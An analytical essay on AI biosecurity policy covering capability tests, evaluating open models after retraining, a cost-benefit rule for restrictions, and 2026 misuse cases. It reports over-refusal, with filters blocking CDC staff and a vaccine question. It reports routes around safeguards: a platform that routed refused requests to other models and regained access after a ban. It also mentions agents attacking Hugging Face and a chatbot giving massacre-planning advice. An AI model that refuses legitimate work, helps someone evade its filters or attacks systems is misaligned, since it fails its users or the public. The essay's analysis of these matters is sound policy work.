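Novice trials are poorly suited to biological tools, and the proposal is a good answer to that problem. An earlier version, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), argues that asking whether a tool helps with "bioweapons planning" is ambiguous, leaves too much out, and is hard to apply beyond language models. A test of whether a tool can redesign a virus's surface does not depend on who uses the tool or why, so it covers accidents by well-meaning scientists as well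 as attacks.

That independence from the user is also a weakness. A committee reviewing an experiment can ask what it is for and whether a safer method would do, but people testing a model can't, because the model will have many users with different purposes. Designing viral variants that escape existing immunity was the only capability on Pannu and colleagues' list that they counted as fully realised and scientifically validated. Vaccine developers want the same ability to prepare for new variants. The test can identify a model that needs control, but someone still has to decide who should have access.

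Categories of research are also hard to turn into numbers. In a hypothetical example, 1% of the designs from existing tools work, compared with 5% from a new model. A laboratory would need an average of 100 attempts to get its first success with the existing tools and 20 with the new model. If each attempt takes a day, the model saves 80 days. If an automated laboratory makes 1,000 attempts a day, it saves about two hours. A threshold based only on the model's success rate would apply equally to both cases.

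Testing the most worrying abilities directly would mean making dangerous organisms, so Pannu and colleagues suggest proxy tests, which use something harmless and closely track the ability of concern. But a model's skill may not carry over from one kind of virus to another. Evo 2, which was trained on viruses that infect bacteria but not on those that infect animals and plants, did poorly on human viruses. A test based only on bacterial viruses could make a harmless model look dangerous, and other gaps in training data could cause a test to miss a real danger.

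Finally, people can change a tool after it is tested. The developers of an earlier open genomic model had also left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. Pannu and colleagues describe how other scientists added such viruses through further training within a few weeks. An evaluator should therefore test an open model both as released and after the kind of retraining that a competent group could carry out.

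The proposal is more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding how much ability is too much. The Trump administration has also removed most of the official support it might have built on. In January 2025 it revoked a 2023 executive order that required developers to report very large models trained mainly on biological sequences. It later replaced the 2024 pathogen policy, which recommended oversight of computational models that could help design dangerous agents. The new policy's seven outcomes would still make a reasonable starting list for the federal group that is to monitor AI and biology.

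### One project under both systems

Suppose a university team wants to modify an animal virus to carry a vaccine into human cells. The virus is not a select agent. The team will use an AI tool to design the change, then order the DNA and build the virus.

If a university team downloads a protein-design model from another university, no US rule requires anyone to check who the team is or what it plans to do. Even the EU AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research, as Pannu and colleagues note. If the team instead uses a general-purpose model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the company's filters may block some of its questions, and the team may have to apply for vetted access. Whether anyone checks a team's identity can therefore depend on which model it uses, even when the work is the same.

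The pathogen policy exempts purely computational design, but not a proposal that also covers building the virus. A team could keep the exemption for the design work by applying for separate grants for design and construction. Reviewers would then see the construction proposal only after the team had finished the design, and perhaps published it.

To get federal money for the construction, the lead investigator must decide whether building the virus could meet the policy's definition of dangerous research. Changing which species or tissues a virus infects is one of the policy's seven outcomes, so the decision depends on whether the result could seriously harm society. If the investigator thinks it could, the project needs review by the university's committee and then by a federal body that does not exist yet, so it must wait. If not, the investigator attests that the project is outside the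 definitions, and probably nobody will audit the claim.

If a private foundation funds the project, the university must still assess it because the university receives federal life-science funding. It must also report the project to its main funding agency if the definitions apply. But the U.S. government only "strongly encourages" universities to stop dangerous research that others fund.

The team then orders DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with other executives and scientists, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders, Nextgov reported. Screening would give someone outside the university a chance to question the design. It would not stop a person who copied a published design and ordered from a supplier that did not screen, so Pannu and colleagues consider screening necessary but insufficient.

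In the laboratory, the university's biosafety committee chooses the containment. NIH's draft policy would cover the work even if NIH had not paid for it, because the university receives NIH money and the virus is genetically modified. If the virus turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the rules for federally funded research require the team to stop work and report it.

The team could use its laboratory results to train the AI tool further and publish a better version, which might be more useful for designing human viruses than anything the team built. Neither system has a rule for this, because the pathogen policy does not prohibit this kind of computational work and company tiers do not apply to a university's model.

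*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing a model's capabilities, its intended use and safer alternatives before research begins, and repeating the review as the work continues. The university's committee could do this for both the original tool and the retrained one, but it would need someone who understands AI models. The pathogen policy does not require the committee to have that expertise, and the policy's list of expertise for the federal review body includes cybersecurity but not AI.

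If the same scientists left to start a privately funded company, they would no longer need to attest to the government or go through NIH's biosafety system. Unless they used a select agent, most of the remaining checks would come from other companies, namely the DNA supplier and the developer of any closed model they used.

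## Should a tier wait for demonstrated harm?

The filters on a commercial AI model may be one of the few checks on the work of a privately funded laboratory in the United States. Developers introduced those filters before anyone had traced a biological attack, or a serious attempt at one, to a model, and nobody has publicly traced one since. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a bioweapons project by itself, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen, but argues that this absence should not end the inquiry.

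### What three quiet years are worth

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 2% a year. The chance of getting through three years without one is 0.98³, or about 94%. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, the figure is 0.999³, or 99.7%. Three quiet years were very likely in either case, so they barely help us tell which rate is right. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now put about 51% on the lower one. For the lower rate to become ten times as likely as the higher, we would have to wait

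ln 10 ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 120 years.

Yet the two rates justify very different levels of concern. If an attack would kill a million people, an annual rate of 2% means 20,000 expected deaths a year, and 0.1% means 1,000.

The years without demonstrated harm are evidence against more extreme claims about the risk. If the yearly chance of harm were 50%, the chance of seeing none in three years would be only one in eight. But this calculation assumes a constant risk, and the models of 2026 are much better at biology than those of 2023, so most of the record concerns weaker models.

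The record of people who could have attempted an attack without AI is longer. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, but the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. David Manheim, who runs a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have the expertise.

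This is much more reassuring about biologists than about everyone else, because the fear is that AI will supply expertise to people who already have the motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument in an essay that Transformer quotes. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and some of the skill when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people, and probably would have killed far more if the method of release had been less crude. Better advice on releasing the sarin might have raised the toll, but most AI tests concentrate on laboratory work.

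### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The main reason to act before harm is demonstrated is that a developer cannot get a dangerous model's weights back after publishing them. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about hazardous biological data on the open web. A developer that restricts a model unnecessarily can loosen the filters later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after two months, so it makes sense to err toward restriction while evidence is still coming in.

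That reasoning is strong for open weights but weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it at any time. For a hosted model, the argument has to rest on the harm itself being irreversible. OpenAI could learn from its agents' attack on Hugging Face because the damage was limited, but a developer might learn that its biological safeguards were too weak only after an epidemic had begun.

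Defences also take time to build. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that we should therefore judge AI by what it will be able to do once those defences are ready, which may be years away. He draws on Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT, who points out that an attacker could make many attempts. Even if a design tool worked only one time in a thousand, the chance that at least one of a thousand designs worked would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

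Esvelt says that models of this kind don't exist yet, and the calculation somewhat overstates how dangerous they would be. It treats the designs as independent, although designs from one model may share a flaw and fail together. Each attempt also needs laboratory work. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) calls the amount of manual work a barrier to weaponization, even after researchers used AI to create new viruses that infect bacteria.

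Smith says that refusing to believe in a danger until people die is a foolish way to manage risk. This is a fair answer to anyone who insists on waiting for casualties, but it does not address the view of the futurist Ramez Naam, whom Smith debated. Naam thinks that a virus capable of ending civilisation is out of reach even with AI. He disputes how likely the harm is, and a sceptic can do that without wanting to wait for an attack.

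### The case for stronger evidence

Precaution can also do harm, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, regulators should act against a possible danger even if the evidence is uncertain. Sunstein objects that regulation creates possible dangers too, so the principle would forbid both acting and doing nothing. For example, a drug regulator that demands more tests may spare some patients a side effect while others die waiting for the medicine.

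Sunstein's argument shows that doubt alone cannot justify a tier, but it does not rule out a tier whose supporters have counted the harms of both imposing it and going without it. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators consider the precautions' downsides.

Another objection is that a tier should respond only to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could find elsewhere. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story, describes how a chatbot told the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who was testing it, how to plan a massacre. The transcript is alarming, but it cannot show how much the chatbot adds to other sources. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting all the information in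 one answer and hunting for the pieces, probably without success. The 2026 trials support him on written tasks, but found no clear effect on how many novices completed the laboratory work. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but people disagree about what to do while the measurements remain this uncertain.

Critics also doubt the tests. After the release of Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI asked whether developers' biological evaluations provide real evidence about the risk. But a poor test can overstate or understate the risk. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, warns that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security. As evidence that a determined person can learn complex technical work from written instructions, it cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive. One successful bomber is weak evidence about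 viruses, and the example leaves out everyone who tried and gave up. The warning still holds, because uncertainty about a test is a reason to improve it and doesn't show that the model is safe.

Expert opinion cannot fill the gap by itself. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that 70% of the more than 100 national security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. Because the figure combines the present with the near future, we can't tell from it how many think the risk has already increased.

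Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them uncritically. In an article republished by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wonders whether warnings of doom are a ploy to raise a company's value before it sells shares, and guesses that the truth is somewhere in the middle.

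It is reasonable to suspect that companies exaggerate danger, since a dangerous model sounds like a capable one. But companies also have reasons to play danger down, because refusals annoy customers and a higher tier can require expensive security. Anthropic's own evidence left open whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, so if the company had wanted only to sound powerful, it could have announced that the model had. These conflicting motives make a company's verdict hard to interpret either way, so they are a better argument for outside testing than for ignoring the warnings.

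### The 2025 exchange on evidence

In 2025, researchers argued over how much evidence AI rules should require. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that a high standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They compared calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They proposed that governments begin with rules that help people find and study risks.

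Later that year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* that scientific understanding should guide AI policy. They also wanted policy to help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring more transparency and protecting independent researchers.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, because both recommend rules that generate evidence. But disclosure rules don't settle the harder question of what a developer should do with a particular model in the meantime, such as whether a chatbot should answer a virology question today. If it answers while researchers are still collecting evidence, a mistake could harm the public, but refusing would deny scientists help with their work.

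The tobacco comparison is also limited because tobacco companies were disputing growing evidence of deaths that had already occurred, whereas biological tiers concern deaths that might occur. It works better as a warning about who controls the evidence. AI developers hold the models, the test results and the records of what users ask, so a government that waits for them to volunteer proof may not get it for a long time.

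### A rule for weighing the two errors

The arguments become easier to compare when both kinds of error appear in one calculation. Let p be the yearly probability that someone will use the unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe, L the loss, a the share of that loss the safeguards would avert, and C the yearly cost to legitimate users. A developer should restrict the model if

p × L × a > C.

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year (p) of causing a $1 trillion loss (L), and safeguards costing $100 million a year (C) would avert 30% of the expected loss (a). The safeguards would avert an expected loss of $300 million a year, three times their cost, so the developer should restrict the model. The safeguards break even when the annual probability is C ÷ (L × a), or about one in 3,000.

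| Invented case | p | a | Expected loss averted | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1% | 30% | $300 million | $100 million | Restrict |
| More likely attack | 2% | 30% | $6 billion | $100 million | Restrict |
| Less likely attack | 0.01% | 30% | $30 million | $100 million | Don't restrict |
| Equivalent open model exists | 0.1% | 2% | $20 million | $100 million | Don't restrict |
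| Same, and legitimate users switch too | 0.1% | 2% | $20 million | $10 million | Restrict |

The first two rows use the two attack rates that could not be told apart after three years without an attack. With these figures, the developer should restrict the model at either rate, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. It would matter a great deal if the true rate might be 0.01%.

The answer can reverse when people can download an equally capable model without safeguards. Most attackers would then use that model, and the share of the loss averted might fall from 30% to 2%. But legitimate users can switch too, which reduces the cost of restriction. If that cost fell to $10 million, restricting the closed model would still be worthwhile. The result depends on whether attackers or legitimate users switch more readily, and a determined attacker will probably go to more trouble than a busy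 scientist. If open models trail closed ones by only about four months, a developer may have to repeat the calculation soon after a release.

Sunstein's objection would add another cost. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, and that restrictions slow research enough to make the pandemic 0.2% more expensive. That adds an expected cost of 0.02 × $10 trillion × 0.002, or $400 million. Restriction would then cost $500 million in the starting case, and the developer should not impose it. Access for verified scientists would remove much of this cost, since they are the people most likely to develop a vaccine.

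A developer can also choose how much to block. If a narrower filter averted 28% of the loss at a cost of $15 million, its net benefit would be $265 million, compared with $200 million for the broad filter in the starting case. The narrower filter would be the better choice even though it averted slightly less of the loss.

The rule is easy to abuse. Anyone who raises the imagined loss to $100 trillion can justify the starting restriction at a yearly probability of one in 300,000, and nobody can check such a probability. Opponents of the restriction can abuse the rule too, by imagining a cure that the filters would prevent. The calculation is therefore most useful for finding out which number people disagree about. Two of its terms, the share of loss averted and the cost to legitimate users, can be at least partly observed, and events in 2026 provided some evidence on both.

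### Five biology cases and their disputed meaning

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, an account of how people had misused its models, including five cases in biology. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

| Work | What Claude did | What the filters did |
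|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity, for work at a military institute | Later edited research documents | Blocked the application; the users' platform then sent refused requests to other companies' models |
| Plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals | Mostly clerical help with analysis, study design and ideas | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
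| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour | Did not block it, as the work aimed to weaken the virus |
| Catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, with an explicit medical aim | Helped build both | Largely allowed it, by design |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and wrote deliberately vague progress reports | Largely allowed it, by design |

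None of these cases amounts to demonstrated harm. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude. Some accounts went further. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jetelina listed the cases, including the venom project, which had a medical aim, as examples of people trying to do harm.

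Other scientists, whose reactions Wain-Hobson collected from several news reports, were more sceptical. Kristian Andersen described the work as basic research and worried that companies could shut down science they disliked. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said nobody could tell from the account whether the work was connected to a weapons programme, and he would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding. The virologist Marc Eloit had seen nothing in the cases that people could not have done without AI, though he thought AI made the methods accessible to more people. Esvelt saw no evidence of an imminent attack either, but was very worried about how unprepared the United States would be for one.

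Wain-Hobson objects that none of the scientists in these news reports mentioned that all five sets of users had hidden their identities, behaviour he considers unlike that of conscientious researchers. Hiding their identities is weaker evidence of bad intent than it seems, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries where the users worked. Anyone there had to disguise their location to use it, even to study something harmless. The vague progress reports in the fifth case are more suspicious, because hiding a toxin's name does not help anyone get round a regional block.

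Outsiders can't resolve the dispute because Anthropic didn't name the countries or institutions and withheld many of the scientific details. It had good reasons, including the safety of people who may have done nothing wrong. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a rule that treated every such user as a weapons developer would usually be wrong.

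The cases reveal more about safeguards than about intentions. The bird flu researcher got only limited help, which suggests that the filters reduced the model's contribution. But users can get round restrictions. The operator of the chikungunya platform wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model, and regained access to Claude within days of a ban. Under the rule, the share of loss averted may therefore be substantial for someone who stays with one company but small for someone who switches between companies.

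Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The third, fourth and fifth cases support the claim about filters, because the requests looked like legitimate science and some probably were. The claim about trusted users goes beyond the evidence, because it assumes that other companies' models don't offer similar help, and the first case gives some reason to doubt that.

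### Blocked questions during an outbreak

The burden on legitimate users also became more concrete in 2026. In April an outbreak of hantavirus began aboard a Dutch cruise ship, the MV Hondius. By mid-May at least 11 passengers had confirmed or suspected cases, including three who died, according to PhillyVoice's *CDC boosts staff monitoring hantavirus but says public health risk remains low* (2026). The strain can spread between people, though not easily. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded its hantavirus team from three people to about 100.

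In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude's restrictions had hindered CDC staff during the outbreak. Critics of precaution predict this kind of failure, in which a safeguard against epidemics hinders the response to one. The timing makes it worse, because a team that has grown so quickly probably includes many people who are new to the virus and have basic questions.

Around the same time, a technology forum user called pell complained about such a block in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. The user reported asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The filters paused the chat and offered to continue it with Sonnet 4. One anonymous post is weak evidence of how often this happened, but the question was reasonable. Sonnet 4 is also one of the two models that the bird flu researcher used for weeks, so the filters directed a harmless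 question and a worrying project to the same weak model.

The CDC case is a strong argument against broad filters with no exceptions, but a much weaker one against tiers. A developer can verify a government health agency more easily than almost any other customer. The developer could approve such agencies before an emergency and let them add staff quickly when one begins. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels include a similar exception for outbreaks.

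Counting reports is a poor way to compare wrongly blocking a scientist with wrongly helping an attacker. The scientist can complain the same day, but the attacker will keep quiet. Some of the harm from restriction is equally hard to see, because a researcher who gives up on a question may never tell anyone. To measure that harm, a developer could ask a random sample of blocked users what they were working on and have independent biologists judge how many of the blocks were justified.

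### Tiers that expire

Precautionary tiers tend to outlast the doubt that led to them. Anthropic never announced an end to Claude Opus 4's provisional ASL-3 designation, for example. In September 2026 it wrote that tests had clearly placed Opus 4 well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That finding concerns help to experts, but Anthropic had introduced the tier because it was unsure how much the model could help novices.

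A developer could announce that a precautionary designation will expire after 12 months, which would force it to publish new evidence, explain why the old evidence still justifies the restrictions, or let them lapse. It could review the designation sooner if an equivalent open model appeared or if a safeguard blocked many legitimate users. US officials already review the select agent list on a fixed schedule.

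A deadline may arrive while the doubt remains. If the tier then lapses automatically, a developer can escape a restriction by doing nothing, but if the tier continues automatically, the deadline has no effect. A sensible compromise is to first relax the restrictions that the developer can easily restore. For example, it could narrow a filter or admit more verified users for a few months while watching for misuse. It should never publish the weights just because a deadline has passed, since publication can't be reversed.

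Expiry works better if someone has to produce the missing evidence before the deadline. If the yearly probability of an attack in the invented example is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, restricting the model averts an expected $165 million in harm a year and costs $100 million, for a net benefit of $65 million. If the developer knew the probability, it would restrict the model only at 0.1%, where the net benefit is $200 million, so the average net benefit would be $100 million. Evidence that revealed the true probability would therefore be worth up to $35 million a year.

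A large enough novice trial could detect a doubling in laboratory success, but it would not measure how many people want to attack. Monitoring users gives some information about intentions, which is one reason to require developers to keep suitable records and share their findings with outside reviewers. Testing blocked requests on rival models would help estimate how much harm a restriction prevents. None of this work would help the decision if the developer would keep the tier whatever the result, so the developer should say in advance what finding would lead it to relax the restrictions.

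Developers have little reason to pay for such studies now. Once a company has built the filters, keeping them may be cheaper than running a large trial, and users bear much of the burden of staying in the tier. A regulator could change this by allowing a precautionary designation to continue only if the developer contributed to an independent study. The study would have to examine a level of ability instead of one product, because companies replace models so quickly that a model could be retired before its results arrived.
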